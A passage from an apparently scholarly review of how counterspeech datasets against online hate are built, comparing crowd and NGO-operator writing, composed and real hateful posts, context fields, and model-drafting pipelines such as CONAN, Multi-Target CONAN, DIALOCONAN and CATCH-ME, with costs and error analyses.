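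Nobody has compared CrowdCounter with expert-written data, so it doesn't show that crowd workers can match operators. It has no category for facts, the type operators use most often. Because its variety depends on assigned types, it also doesn't show whether writers would choose a suitable type for a given post, which operators have to do every time they reply.

Settling the question would take an experiment in which crowd workers and operators answer the same messages under the same instructions, and no published study seems to have done this. In the closest recent study, by Martone and colleagues, operators and fact-checkers corrected drafts written in the combined style, but both groups were experts and neither wrote responses from scratch. According to *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Jones and colleagues asked crowd workers how hard it was to write counterspeech from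 NGO guidelines, but the researchers had no direct access to operators. The review also found that commissioning experts is the least common way to obtain counterspeech, so few teams could run the full comparison.

A team could get much of the answer without new writing by operators, who have already answered CONAN's 136 English hateful texts. Two equal groups of crowd workers could answer the same texts, one following Qian's instructions and the other following the operators' instructions and guidelines. Comparing the two crowd groups would show the effect of the task, and comparing the second group with the operators would show most of the effect of expertise. If each group wrote three responses per text, the workers would write 816 responses. At the 2.52 minutes per response that Schmidt and Koch measured, this would take about 34 hours and cost about $410 at $12 an hour.

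The coders shouldn't know who wrote which response. The team would also need to record any text that workers paste, because CONAN is public and a worker's chatbot might reproduce an operator's answer. It would also be worth paying two or three operators to say which responses they would send. The operators' own responses shouldn't count as correct by default, since annotators in CONAN's own test rejected many of them.

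## Choosing the hate speech and the context that writers answer

Crowd workers and operators had different training and were given different hate speech to answer. A realistic pair needs both a realistic hateful message and a realistic reply, and commissioned datasets differ mainly in how realistic the message is. Their replies are all artificial because nobody posts them, though most are short enough to post on social media. Only 2% of CONAN's English responses exceed Twitter's 280-character limit.

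| Dataset | Hateful messages | What the writer saw |
|---|---|---|
| CONAN | Short texts that NGO trainers and operators made up | One message |
| Gab and Reddit data | Real posts | The whole conversation, plus the title and text of the submission on Reddit |
| CrowdCounter | Real Gab posts, without the slur-heavy ones | One post |
| CATCH-ME | Texts invented around fact-checking articles and NGO reports | The dialogue so far |

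### Composed and real messages

Chung and colleagues asked trainers to compose the hateful texts because trainers can cover the usual arguments against Islam fairly evenly, whereas a search of a platform finds only posts that contain the search terms. Composing the texts also avoids losing data when posts are deleted and exposing the people who reply to them.

When trainers compose the hate speech, they also draw on what they know about their own country. The treatment of women accounts for 25% of the topic labels on the French texts but 4% on the English and Italian ones. Islamisation accounts for 36% on the Italian texts and 7% on the French ones. A list of search terms translated from one language into the others would probably have missed these differences.

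Hateful texts written for a dataset are shorter and tidier than real posts. CONAN's average 22 words in English and 9 in French, while posts in the Gab and Reddit data average 36 and 58, counting harmless ones. Real posts also leave much of their argument unstated. *ASOHMO*, a corpus by Furman and colleagues, marks the conclusion and justification in hateful tweets, and some of these conclusions are only a hashtag about building a border wall. For *Is Safer Better?* (2024), the researchers wanted premises and conclusions in full sentences, so they created new texts instead of using the corpus. That suited their study, but a response model trained only on full sentences has no examples from which to learn what a hashtag implies.

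Saha and colleagues argue that a system built on composed hate speech "cannot be deployed on actual social media platforms". Yu and colleagues argue more mildly that invented language is rarely as rich as real language and that models trained on it may not transfer. Neither team tested its claim. CrowdCounter's posts also differ from those on a real platform, because its filter for slur-heavy posts removed about a sixth of the available abusive Gab posts, including ones a deployed system would encounter.

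The CONAN paper comes closest to providing a test. Chung and colleagues searched Twitter for phrases such as "stop Islam" and picked out 100 tweets that were hateful. A program compared each tweet with CONAN's English pairs, giving more weight to rare words, and returned the response from the closest pair. Annotators agreed that 18% of these responses were very relevant to the tweet. When the researchers added two paraphrases of the hateful text to each pair, the figure rose to 27%.

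The gain is less certain than the researchers suggest. A plain chi-squared test on 18 and 27 out of 100 gives a p-value of about 0.13, but they report one below 0.01, perhaps because they counted each of the three annotators' judgements separately.

Even with paraphrases, nearly three-quarters of the tweets did not get a reply that annotators agreed was very relevant, although all the tweets were on CONAN's only topic. This gives Saha's objection some support, but the program matched words rather than meanings and could choose only from responses to 136 texts. The paraphrases raised the number of different words in those texts from 947 to 1,631, which may explain most of any improvement. Nobody has run the same test with an equally small collection of real posts, so the failures could be due to the size of the collection rather than to its texts being composed.

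*Empowering NGOs in Countering Online Hate Messages* (2021) describes a platform that monitored anti-Muslim tweets and suggested replies in English, French and Italian. More than 100 NGO operators from three countries evaluated it. They found it effective and easy to use, and it reduced the time they needed to reply. Given the topic and languages, the suggestions probably drew on CONAN. If so, composed hate messages were good enough for a tool whose user decides what to post, but a system that posts on its own would need stronger evidence.

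For most projects, a mixture of purpose-written and real posts seems sensible. Trainers can write the training messages, perhaps by rewording posts their operators have encountered, and the team can test the model on real posts that it keeps private. The test would show whether the model can handle slang, fragments and slurs.

### How much of the conversation to show

A writer can see the hateful message alone, the message and the conversation around it, or both of these and some information about the community and the message's author. Yu and colleagues had one group of workers label Reddit replies while seeing the comment above each one, and a second group label the same replies without it. The labels differed for 38.3% of the replies. The table groups replies by the label they received with the comment and shows how workers labelled them without it.

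| Label with the comment above | Hate when alone | Counterspeech when alone | Neutral when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57% | 8% | 34% |
| Counterspeech | 19% | 26% | 55% |
| Neutral | 10% | 8% | 82% |

In one thread, a commenter wrote about wanting to foul a woman's mailbox, and someone replied that the poor mail carrier didn't deserve that. The reply looked neutral on its own, but workers who saw the comment it answered recognised it as counterspeech.

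The first row matters most for choosing hateful messages. A third of the hateful replies looked harmless on their own, so a project that selects posts without reading their context will miss this kind of hate, and its writers won't practise answering it. The 38.3% probably overstates the effect of context, though, because two groups of workers would disagree about some replies even if both saw the same text. Yu's team did not measure how often that happens.

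Yu's team showed annotators only one earlier comment because a whole conversation can influence their opinions. Including that comment also raised a classifier's F1 score for counterspeech from 0.38 to 0.44 out of 1. F1 combines how much counterspeech the classifier finds with how often its counterspeech labels are right. Adding the title of the discussion did not help.

Qian and colleagues tested the effect of context on response models by giving two of their models either the complete conversation or only the posts that workers had marked as hateful. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the workers' responses.

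| Model and data | BLEU, whole conversation | BLEU, hateful posts only | METEOR, whole conversation | METEOR, hateful posts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Seq, Gab | 13.2 | 15.0 | 23.0 | 23.6 |
| VAE, Gab | 12.2 | 12.4 | 23.4 | 21.8 |
| Seq2Seq, Reddit | 5.5 | 5.9 | 19.5 | 20.0 |
| VAE, Reddit | 6.8 | 7.0 | 20.2 | 20.1 |

Models given only the hateful posts scored slightly higher on BLEU every time than models given the full conversation, while METEOR favoured neither consistently. Most of the differences are tiny, and none favours the full conversation by much. This was a poor test of whether context helps, because many of the workers' responses simply objected to an offensive word, and a model needs only the offending post to imitate that. The human raters saw only answers from models given the hateful posts alone, so they did not judge whether the full conversation led to better replies.

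The safest choice is to store the conversation and let later users decide how much of it to give a model. The dataset also has to record which comment each response answers. The Gab and Reddit data do not do this when a conversation contains several hateful comments. Invented dialogues such as those in CATCH-ME avoid the problem because each response answers the turn directly before it.

### Tailoring to the target, the claim and the reader

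A dataset seldom covers every group that attracts hate speech. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, tested how models answer hate against a group missing from their training data. The models did better when the training data included a particular group that had something in common with the missing one, not when the training data was more similar to the new messages overall. Researchers can identify such a group in advance, so a team with money for only a few groups could choose ones related to the groups it has to leave out.

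The kind of claim also affects what a good reply needs. *Counter with Evidence!* (2026) introduces FactualCS, a dataset that divides hate speech into stereotypes, misinformation, conspiracy theories, dehumanising language and hate that makes no factual claim. Annotators also recorded the target group, the reason for the label, a search query and supporting evidence where it applied. Writers can use the categories to decide when to look up facts, which would help them answer an invented crime figure but not a comparison of people to vermin.

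When Saha and colleagues named a response type in the prompt, the models' answers became more relevant but also more toxic, and their language got worse. Response types also overlap. CrowdCounter's writers marked additional types on 1,115 of their responses, about a third of the total.

Which type of reply is suitable depends partly on the intended reader. In their 2023 review, Chung and colleagues distinguish replies meant to change the mind of the person who wrote the post, replies for bystanders, and replies that support the people under attack. Facts, empathy and affiliation suit replies to the writer, while denouncing the post and speaking warmly of the target group suit replies that support its members. The bare denunciations that fill the Gab and Reddit data may therefore be more useful than they look, at least for a reader who has just been insulted. A model can't learn when denunciation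 is appropriate from a dataset that doesn't record the intended reader.

### Tailoring to the community and the author

In *Contextualized Counterspeech*, Cima, Avvenuti and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model writes better replies if it knows where a comment appeared and who wrote it. They had 36 versions of a Llama 2 system answer 128 toxic comments from five Reddit forums about US politics. Some versions received up to two previous messages from the thread, ten of the commenter's earlier comments, or a summary of twenty. For others, they fine-tuned the model on Multi-Target CONAN, on the Reddit data from Qian and colleagues, or on about 7,500 ordinary exchanges from the same forums, meant to teach it the community's style.

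A commenter's posting history is often unavailable. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, a 2026 extension of the study, 292 comments were toxic enough and came from long enough threads, but the researchers dropped 164 of them because the commenters had each posted fewer than 20 comments.

The researchers used automatic measures to choose six versions for human rating, along with the unmodified model, and took 20 typical replies from each. On Mechanical Turk, 2,444 participants saw only the toxic comments and the replies, and another 2,353 also saw the forum's name, the previous message and a summary of the author. The 2026 paper adds a count of replies with no moderating language, which are those that don't tell the author what to do, appeal to a norm or open with an instruction. The table combines the two.

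| Fine-tuning | Added to the prompt | Human ratings against the unmodified model | No moderating language | Toxic replies | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | – | 0% | 0% | 56 |
| None | Previous messages | Similar or slightly better | 0% | 0% | 59 |
| None | Previous messages and author's comments | Similar or better | 0% | 0% | 74 |
| Multi-Target CONAN, forum exchanges | Nothing | Worse | 81% | 13% | 19 |
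| Qian's Reddit data | Author's comments | Worse | 36% | 6% | 12 |
| Multi-Target CONAN, Qian's Reddit data | Author's comments | Worse | 66% | 3% | 14 |
| Multi-Target CONAN, forum exchanges | Previous messages and author's comments | Worse | 91% | 9% | 17 |

The third and last rows have the same information in the prompt and differ only in fine-tuning, so the context in the prompt did no harm. Fine-tuning made the replies worse, except that raters found them less artificial. Fine-tuning on forum exchanges also made the model more toxic, which is unsurprising since 19% of those exchanges were toxic.

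The benefit of context was small and inconsistent. Participants who saw only the comment and reply rated the version with previous messages and the author's comments significantly higher for adequacy and for persuading the author. Participants who also saw the context rated only the version with previous messages alone significantly higher for persuading the author. Raters agreed very little. The version with the most context also wrote the longest replies, so raters may have been rewarding length.

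The results for Multi-Target CONAN are harder to interpret. After fine-tuning on it alone, 83% of the model's replies contained no moderating language, compared with none of the unmodified model's. But the NGOs' guidelines instruct operators to challenge the message and not the person. A reply such as "Studies show that migrants overall pay in more than they take out" has no moderating language but is good counterspeech. The raters judged whether a reply would restore civil discussion, which favours a moderator's style. Also, most of the toxic comments were obscene or insulting and made no claim about a group, so a model trained to rebut claims had little to rebut.

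The fine-tuned models also had faults unrelated to style. Between 20% and 41% of their replies were under ten tokens long, cut off, or partly copied from the toxic comment.

Favourable ratings also do not show that a reply works. The 2026 paper describes a field experiment by Bär and colleagues in which contextualised replies from a language model increased toxicity, while generic warnings reduced later hateful posts. The automatic measures were no more reliable. The two versions that raters liked best had ranked last in their groups on those measures.

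It is safer for dataset builders to store the context with each pair and supply it in the prompt, because training a model on a community's ordinary conversations also teaches it that community's bad habits.

### What practitioners ask before replying

These experiments use the context that researchers could easily collect, which leaves out much of what practitioners want to know. In the focus groups on gender-based violence in *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, the researchers showed the five organisations real hateful posts, mostly from X, and asked how best to respond. Before discussing wording, participants asked when a post had appeared because, like Get the Trolls Out, they were wary of reviving old posts. They also asked how many people had viewed or shared it, which helped them weigh the value of replying against their own safety.

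Participants also asked about the author. Those from two groups said they would use sarcasm or shaming against someone with a large following. For a young person at risk of being drawn further into extremism, they preferred a kinder reply that encourages reflection, such as asking how the author would feel if the target were their sister. The same message could therefore need opposite replies depending on who wrote it. Two organisations added that, in small communities and ethnic minority groups, the author often knows the target and spreads lies or private images to isolate her. This harassment needs a different reply from dogpiling, in which many accounts attack one person at once.

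Some participants wanted a single response to shut down the author of the hate speech, point the target to support and inform bystanders. A dataset that labels each response with one type and no intended reader can't represent such a reply properly.

Existing datasets record almost none of this context. About 43% of the studies in the accompanying review don't mention which group the hate speech attacks, and most of the studies that name the group make no use of that information. The researchers found no dataset that records whether a response addresses the author, the target or the bystanders, and none that distinguishes harassment from dogpiling.

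The focus groups are also relevant to the choice between composed and real hate messages. Participants said that people who post hate speech keep inventing spellings to get past moderation, but one organisation observed that the abuse on newer platforms is mostly the same abuse in a new form. The arguments in composed messages may therefore stay current longer than the wording, and a project could update the wording without commissioning every response again.

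These views come from five organisations concerned with one kind of abuse, and the researchers did not test whether replies that take account of the extra information work better. Still, most of this information is easy to record at the time and hard to recover later.

### Fields to collect

The review suggests collecting details such as views and followers automatically, training annotators to identify the kind of abuse and the people involved, and consulting organisations about illegal language and sources of support. The invented record below also includes any claim the post implies and the decision whether to reply.

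| Field | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the message | Researcher | Composed by an NGO trainer |
| Hateful message | Trainer, or software for a real post | "Immigrants get every council flat round here and we get nothing." |
| Previous message | Trainer or software | A neighbour says she has waited four years for a flat. |
| Community | Trainer or software | Residents' group for a small town |
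| Age of the post | Trainer or software | Three hours |
| Views and shares | Trainer or software | 100–500 views, no shares |
| Author's reach | Trainer or software | Under 100 followers |
| Author's earlier posts | Trainer or annotator | No other hateful posts |
| Author's link to the target | Trainer or annotator | None known |
| Target group | Annotator | Immigrants |
| Implied claim | Annotator | The council favours immigrants over local people. |
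| Kind of abuse | Trained annotator | False claim about a group, not aimed at one person |
| Possibly illegal | NGO | No |
| Decision | Operator | Reply |
| Intended reader | Operator | The author first, then the neighbours |
| Response type | Operator | Affiliation and counter-question |
| Response | Operator | "Four years is a miserable wait, and I'd be angry too. But the council publishes its rules for who gets a flat. Which of them favours immigrants?" |
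| Evidence or support | Operator or NGO | The council's published allocation rules |

If the same message came from an account with 80,000 followers, the operator might write for the bystanders, leave out the sympathy and put the allocation rules first. If the post were two years old, the operator might decide not to reply, and the record would end with the reason for that decision. Such records would also help a response model learn when not to reply.

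Composed messages make this kind of variation easy because a trainer can attach two or three situations to one text and give each to a different operator, whereas a real post comes with only one. The variation is necessary, since a model can't learn how an author's reach matters if every author in the training data has a small following.

Real posts need more care, because an exact date, follower count and quotation together could identify the author. Ranges such as "100–500 views" keep most of the useful information. The post's age should be given as of the operator's reply, because the time since the dataset's release is irrelevant to whether a reply would have revived the post.

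## Having a model draft and experts correct

Operators take about eight minutes to write a response from scratch, so 5,000 responses would take them about 667 hours. Correcting a draft should be quicker, and since 2020 several teams have had a model write pairs of hate speech and responses for people to approve, edit or discard. Tekiroğlu and colleagues called this an author-reviewer method, in which the author is a model and the reviewers can be operators, people without special training, a classifier or a combination of these.

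### The author-reviewer experiment

The researchers used a GPT-2 model that they had fine-tuned on CONAN to draft new pairs. Given a hateful message, the model wrote a response and then continued with new hateful messages and responses to them. The researchers discarded the first response and kept the rest, which gave them about 2,700 new pairs without collecting more hate speech.

Three annotators without expertise in counterspeech then scored the pairs from 0 (unsuitable) to 3 (extremely good), with two annotators scoring each pair. A lenient filter kept pairs that both annotators scored at least 1 (suitable after small changes), which was a third of them. A strict filter kept pairs that both scored at least 2 (suitable as written), which was a tenth. The researchers also trained a classifier as a third filter, using 1,373 good pairs and as many bad ones. It passed 40% of the drafts, and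 in a test about three-quarters of the pairs it passed were good.

Five operators then judged 80 pairs each, some from each filter and some unfiltered. They approved good pairs, edited those that needed a small change, and discarded any response that was irrelevant or needed rewriting.

| What the operators received | Expert seconds per pair | Share they kept | Repetition rate | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
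| No drafts | 480 | – | 2.72 | – |
| Unfiltered drafts | 76 | 45% | 3.56 | 0.73 |
| Drafts from the lenient filter | 72 | 54% | 4.31 | 0.70 |
| Drafts from the classifier | 68 | 63% | 4.48 | 0.68 |
| Drafts from the strict filter | 49 | 72% | 5.70 | 0.65 |

Tekiroğlu's team defined the time as the average "needed to obtain a proper pair", which most naturally means all the time operators spent, including on discarded drafts, divided by the number of pairs they kept. If it were instead the time per draft examined, each kept pair would have taken 169 seconds without a filter and 68 with the strict one, and drafts would still have saved a lot of time.

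The size of the saving is less certain. The 480 seconds come from CONAN's writing sessions, which had different operators and a different task, and the trial had no group that wrote without drafts. The trial was also small. If the operators' 400 judgements were spread evenly, each row with drafts is based on 100 pairs. The gap between 45% and 72% is too large to be due to chance, but the gap between 54% and 63% could be.

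The operators made few changes to the drafts they kept. HTER was between 0.1 and 0.2 in every condition, well under the 0.4 limit, because they edited only the drafts that were easy to fix and discarded the rest.

### Why strict filters favour generic replies

As the filters became stricter, operators kept more of the drafts, but the drafts became more alike. When the researchers read the pairs that passed the strict filter, they found a much higher share of generic responses, such as "This is not true" and "How can you say this about an entire faith?"

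A pair passed only if both annotators liked it, which favoured generic responses because few people object to them. A response that quotes a crime figure or risks a joke is easier to doubt, and one low score removed it. The annotators worked quickly, spending about 35 seconds per score, and were told to trust their intuition. Versions of the classifier with very high precision also favoured generic responses, such as "Evidence please?", so the researchers chose one that balanced precision against the share of good pairs it found.

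Filters also remove many drafts that operators would have kept. Operators kept 45 of every 100 unfiltered drafts. The lenient filter passed 33 of every 100, and operators kept 18 of those. Out of every 100 drafts written, operators kept 25 with the classifier and 7 with the strict filter, which lost about five-sixths of the usable drafts. A model can write more drafts at almost no cost, so random losses would hardly matter, but the lost drafts seem to have been the more distinctive ones.

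### The hours for 5,000 pairs

Multiplying the expert seconds by 5,000 gives the operators' hours. The non-expert annotators' time must first be corrected for the pairs that operators later reject. Each draft gets two scores at 35 seconds each, or 70 seconds in total, and only one draft in ten passes the strict filter, so annotators spend about 703 seconds for each pair they pass on. Operators reject 28% of those pairs, which raises the annotators' time to 703/0.72, or about 976 seconds, for each pair in the dataset. The same correction raises the published 215 seconds for the lenient filter to 398.

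| Condition | Drafts needed | Expert hours | Non-expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drafts | 0 | 667 | 0 |
| Unfiltered drafts | 11,000 | 106 | 0 |
| Lenient filter | 28,000 | 100 | 553 |
| Classifier | 20,000 | 94 | 0 |
| Strict filter | 70,000 | 68 | 1,356 |

Most of the saving in expert time comes from having drafts to correct, even without filtering. The strict filter saves another 38 expert hours but takes 1,356 non-expert hours, about 36 for each expert hour saved. At $12 an hour, saving one expert hour this way costs more than $430, and the resulting dataset is more repetitive. The lenient filter takes about 100 non-expert hours per expert hour saved. If the expert times were actually per draft examined, the strict filter would save 140 expert hours, but each would still take nearly ten non-expert hours.

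The classifier's training examples came partly from the annotators' scores, which took about 52 hours to collect, and the table does not count those hours toward the classifier. It saves 11 expert hours on a dataset of this size, so it would save time overall only on a larger one. Most projects would do better to give operators unfiltered drafts and let them discard the bad ones.

### Retraining the model on corrected drafts

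Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection*, fed the corrected pairs back into the model to improve its next drafts, producing Multi-Target CONAN, a dataset of 5,003 English pairs. Twenty operators from two NGOs first spent about a month writing 880 pairs on hate against nine groups, including Muslims, migrants, Jews, women and disabled people. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on these pairs, and three student interns reviewed its drafts until they had kept about 500. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-2 on all the pairs collected so far, and repeated the process until they had 3,000.

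They then ran four further collections side by side, each starting from the same 3,000 pairs and adding about 500. Each used a different method to make the drafts more varied:

- **Borrowed messages:** GPT-2 answered statements summarising the prejudice in real social media posts, taken from an existing collection.
- **Target labels:** The training data named the group under attack in each pair, so the researchers could ask for drafts about a particular group.
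- **Debate arguments:** Before learning counterspeech, GPT-2 was trained on 128,178 pairs of opposing arguments from Kialo, a debating website.
- **All three:** This variant combined the other methods.

| Drafts | Kept unedited | Kept after editing | HTER | Novelty | Repetition rate | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1.5% | 35.8% | 0.44 | 0.818 | 3.75 | 3.2 |
| Round 2 | 1.9% | 34.0% | 0.41 | 0.792 | 5.00 | 3.2 |
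| Round 3 | 5.7% | 47.1% | 0.35 | 0.766 | 5.88 | 3.3 |
| Round 4 | 10.9% | 50.1% | 0.27 | 0.738 | 7.96 | 4.5 |
| Borrowed messages | 5.1% | 53.1% | 0.33 | 0.755 | 5.49 | 2.1 |
| Target labels | 3.3% | 60.3% | 0.37 | 0.752 | 5.99 | 3.1 |
| Debate arguments | 6.4% | 56.1% | 0.31 | 0.728 | 5.47 | 2.1 |
| All three | 4.2% | 66.2% | 0.35 | 0.760 | 5.59 | 2.1 |

Imbalance, which measures how far the pairs are from an equal split between target groups, was 2.2 in the operators' 880 pairs. The other measures cover the whole pair, including the hateful message, so the repetition rates cannot be compared with those in the earlier trial.

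Over the first four rounds, the share of drafts that students kept rose from 37% to 61%, and those they edited needed fewer changes. But the kept pairs became more repetitive, and by the fourth round more than half of them were about Muslims. The drafts that students accepted unedited were shorter than the others and often formulaic, such as "you cannot say this about an entire religion". Adding such pairs to the training data presumably led the next model to write more of them.

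The hateful messages became repetitive faster than the responses. Between the first and fourth rounds, the messages' repetition rate rose from 6.5 to 15.6, while the responses' rose from 2.4 to 5.7. In the first round, 19% of the words in the kept pairs were new to the dataset and came from the model, and another 10% were new and came from the students. By the fourth round, these shares had fallen to 5% and 3%.

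All four variants reduced repetition and imbalance compared with the fourth round. Reviewers also kept more of the drafts from every variant except the one with borrowed messages, although they accepted fewer unedited. Combining all three methods gave the highest novelty and the fewest discards. Using debate arguments alone did not increase novelty, probably because that model was answering hateful messages already in the dataset. The novelty of the responses alone was almost the same in all four variants (0.741 to 0.745) and barely above the fourth round's 0.737. The variants therefore mainly improved the hateful messages and the balance between groups.

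Some of the improvement in balance probably came from two simpler measures. In the four variants, the researchers gave reviewers only the first five pairs from each run of generated text, so one run could no longer fill the dataset with pairs about the same group. They also chose the starting messages or labels by target group. Any project can adopt both without retraining its model on new material.

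Debate training cannot replace counterspeech examples. A version of GPT-2 trained only on debate arguments from Kialo generated a response proposing that Jews be converted to another religion instead of killed. The response is logically coherent as an objection to killing, but Fanton and colleagues point out that counterspeech also depends on values.

The finished Multi-Target CONAN dataset still covers some groups more than others. Muslims are the target in 27% of the pairs, migrants in 19% and disabled people in only 4%. Operators wrote the seed pairs, which make up 18% of the dataset, and the rest are GPT-2 drafts that students approved or corrected. Only the seed pairs are expert-written, although researchers often describe the whole dataset that way.

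### Building whole dialogues

Arguments usually continue after the first reply, but publishing real conversations could expose the accounts of operators, many of whom work undercover. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (Bonaldi, Dellantonio and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents *DIALOCONAN*, a dataset of invented dialogues. Two operators with over ten years' experience wrote 222 dialogues of four, six or eight turns. The researchers then tested 19 ways of making more, and three student interns corrected the results.

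| Method | Versions tried | Turns deleted | Turns moved | HTER | Repetition rate after editing | Novelty against the operators' dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining pairs from Multi-Target CONAN | 7 | 12% | 18% | 0.18 | 5.4 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrasing the responses in existing dialogues | 6 | – | – | 0.36 | 3.6 | 0.77 |
| Generating whole dialogues | 6 | 41% | 2% | 0.45 | 6.4 | 0.80 |

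Joining pairs took the least correction because people had already approved each response. Students mostly had to adjust the next hateful message to follow from the previous response. Selecting the pairs more carefully made little difference. When a program joined pairs at random, students deleted 12% of the turns and HTER was 0.14. The best method, which matched each response with a hateful message of similar meaning, lowered these figures to 9% and 0.13. Joining pairs whose hateful messages shared two keywords was worse than joining them at random, since the hater often repeated the same message throughout the dialogue.

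Models wrote much worse dialogues when they had little training data. Students deleted between 50% and 85% of the turns written by models fine-tuned on the operators' 222 dialogues alone. After the researchers added the corrected dialogues from the joining stage to the training data, students deleted between 17% and 39%. It is therefore efficient to build the first few hundred dialogues from existing pairs, and only then fine-tune a model to write new ones.

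Bonaldi and colleagues concluded that the correction effort was reasonable for every method, with HTER no higher than 0.4. But HTER averaged 0.45 for generated dialogues, and students had also deleted two-fifths of the turns. The corrected dialogues were plainer than the operators' own, with simpler sentences and turns of about 20 words instead of 26.

DIALOCONAN contains 3,059 dialogues with 16,625 turns, and each of its six target groups accounts for 15% to 19% of the dialogues. A senior NGO expert read a random sample from each stage and approved all of it. This is reassuring about quality, but it doesn't show whether an operator would have written the same dialogues.

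### How recent projects divide the work

Newer language models can write drafts from instructions and documents alone, so a project no longer needs hundreds of expert-written pairs before it can start. The main choice is now how much of the draft an expert sees at once. *First-AID* (Menini, Russo and colleagues, 2025) describes an annotation tool that lets experts write a dialogue by hand, correct a complete draft, or build a dialogue turn by turn by choosing one of three suggestions and editing it. Fifty fact-checkers and NGO members from four countries tried all three methods.

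CATCH-ME, the five-language set of dialogues about hate and misinformation, used the same tool for its main collection, so the two sets of timings can be compared.

| Way of working | First-AID trial, seconds per turn | CATCH-ME, seconds per turn | CATCH-ME, repetition rate after editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing by hand | 212 | 236 | 2.5 |
| Correcting a complete draft | 132 | 96 | 4.3 |
| Building turn by turn | 120 | 165 | 7.9 |

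In the newer studies, drafts made experts 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast, whereas the 2020 trial suggests a factor of more than six. The newer figures are better evidence because each study used the same tool to time both drafted and handwritten dialogues. They also include the time spent marking evidence in source documents, which drafts shorten less than writing time. If these factors held for simple pairs, 5,000 of them would take roughly 270 to 470 expert hours instead of 106, and a cautious budget would use the higher range.

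The two studies differ on which method is faster. Menini and colleagues reported that building a dialogue turn by turn took 479 seconds, against 825 for correcting a complete draft, but the turn-by-turn dialogues were also much shorter, and the time per turn was nearly the same. In CATCH-ME, correcting complete drafts was clearly faster. However, experts' speed in that study ranged from 68 seconds per turn in Italian to 286 in English, so some of the difference between methods may be due to which experts used each method.

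Turn-by-turn drafting also produced the most repetitive dialogues in CATCH-ME. Bonaldi and colleagues suggest that a model repeats itself less when it can plan a whole dialogue in advance. But OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which wrote the complete drafts, often refused to write hateful turns one at a time. For turn-by-turn drafting, the researchers instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on 1,108 dialogues they had already collected. The extra repetition could therefore come from the smaller model or its training data.

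The experts who tried First-AID valued control as well as speed. Writing by hand gave them control but was laborious. Starting from a complete draft was fast, but some answers were repetitive and the dialogue "got stuck". Building the dialogue turn by turn was a compromise between the two, though the model sometimes answered as the wrong character. An operator who has to defend every response may reasonably accept a slower method that offers more control.

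Correcting translations is a fourth way of dividing the work. In CATCH-ME, experts corrected machine translations of English dialogues at 31 seconds per turn in Italian, 85 in Spanish, 134 in Polish and 180 in Maltese. Most of these times are much shorter than writing by hand would take, though the saving for Maltese was small. HTER was above 1 in all four languages, meaning experts made more edits than there were words in the final text. That is hard to reconcile with 31 seconds per turn, unless experts pasted in better translations or the measure was faulty.

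Martone and colleagues had experts correct single responses instead of dialogues. The experts left 40% of GPT-4o mini's 324 drafts unchanged, whereas at least 89% of GPT-2's drafts for Multi-Target CONAN had needed editing or discarding. Operators changed 73% of the drafts in the NGO style, and fact-checkers changed 45% of those in their own style, but fact-checkers rewrote more of the drafts they changed.

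Many of the edits removed wording the model overused. Experts most often deleted "claim" and "false" in the fact-checkers' style, and "important" and "recognize" in the NGO style. Fact-checkers left more of the "important to recognise" phrases in the combined style than operators did, perhaps because they had seen fewer of them. Editors who know a model's stock phrases will catch them sooner, so it makes sense to list them in the editors' instructions.

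Six graduate students compared the original and corrected versions of the 78 most heavily edited responses. They thought the corrected version followed the guidelines better in 68% of comparisons, gave fuller information in 64% and sounded more natural in 63%. The experts' corrections therefore helped on average, but the raters often preferred the original draft and agreed with one another only slightly better than chance.

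In other projects, people check only some of the model's writing. For the dataset in *Counter with Evidence!*, six annotators did all the labelling and evidence-gathering by hand but wrote only 500 of the responses. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the rest, guided by the labels and some of those examples. The annotators rated a random sample for appropriateness, accuracy and persuasiveness. Focusing human effort on the evidence is sensible when false claims are the main worry, but checking a sample only estimates how common errors are and leaves most of them in the data.

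*PANDA* (2025), the first Chinese counterspeech dataset, used language models both to write responses and to judge which were best. The paper reports that the model was of limited use as a judge of Chinese responses. A model that judges drafts may also favor safe, generic replies, as the 2020 classifier did, so a project that uses one should have operators read some of the rejected drafts as well as the accepted ones.

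### False facts in the drafts

The 2020 instructions did not ask operators to check facts, and at 76 seconds per pair they would have had little time to do so. Fanton and colleagues added an instruction to verify every fact and statistic. One GPT-2 draft about transgender people included the claim that hate crimes had fallen since 2014, which was corrected to say that those against queer people had almost doubled. A busy reviewer could easily have missed the error, since the draft was fluent and argued against the hate speech.

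A draft can also be accurate and still do harm. In response to a claim that Jews were behind the 9/11 attacks, GPT-2 generated a reply stating that Muslims had committed them. The reviewers replaced "Muslims" with "al Qaeda extremists" because the draft defended one group by blaming another. A program that checks facts against a database would probably not have flagged the original draft.

Newer projects try to prevent false claims by giving the model a document to work from. The expert can then check the draft against that document, but still has to notice what the draft leaves out. In one of Martone's examples, the draft correctly reported that Barack Obama had expressed concern about immigration, and the expert added that he was speaking as a senator in 2005. This checking is slow. The 324 revisions took about eight minutes each, the same as writing a CONAN response from scratch, although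 the experts were also marking the supporting passages.

Documents help a model much more when they are the right ones. For CATCH-ME, Bonaldi and colleagues had Qwen3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, write responses with and without evidence, and another model rated how faithful they were to the passages the experts had marked. The ratings averaged 2.7 out of 5 without evidence, 3.1 with passages picked by a search program, and 4.1 with the experts' own passages. The best search program placed a marked passage in its top ten for only 60% of the hateful turns. When software chooses the evidence, the reviewer therefore has to check whether the passage is relevant as well as whether the draft matches it.

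### Training and protecting the reviewers

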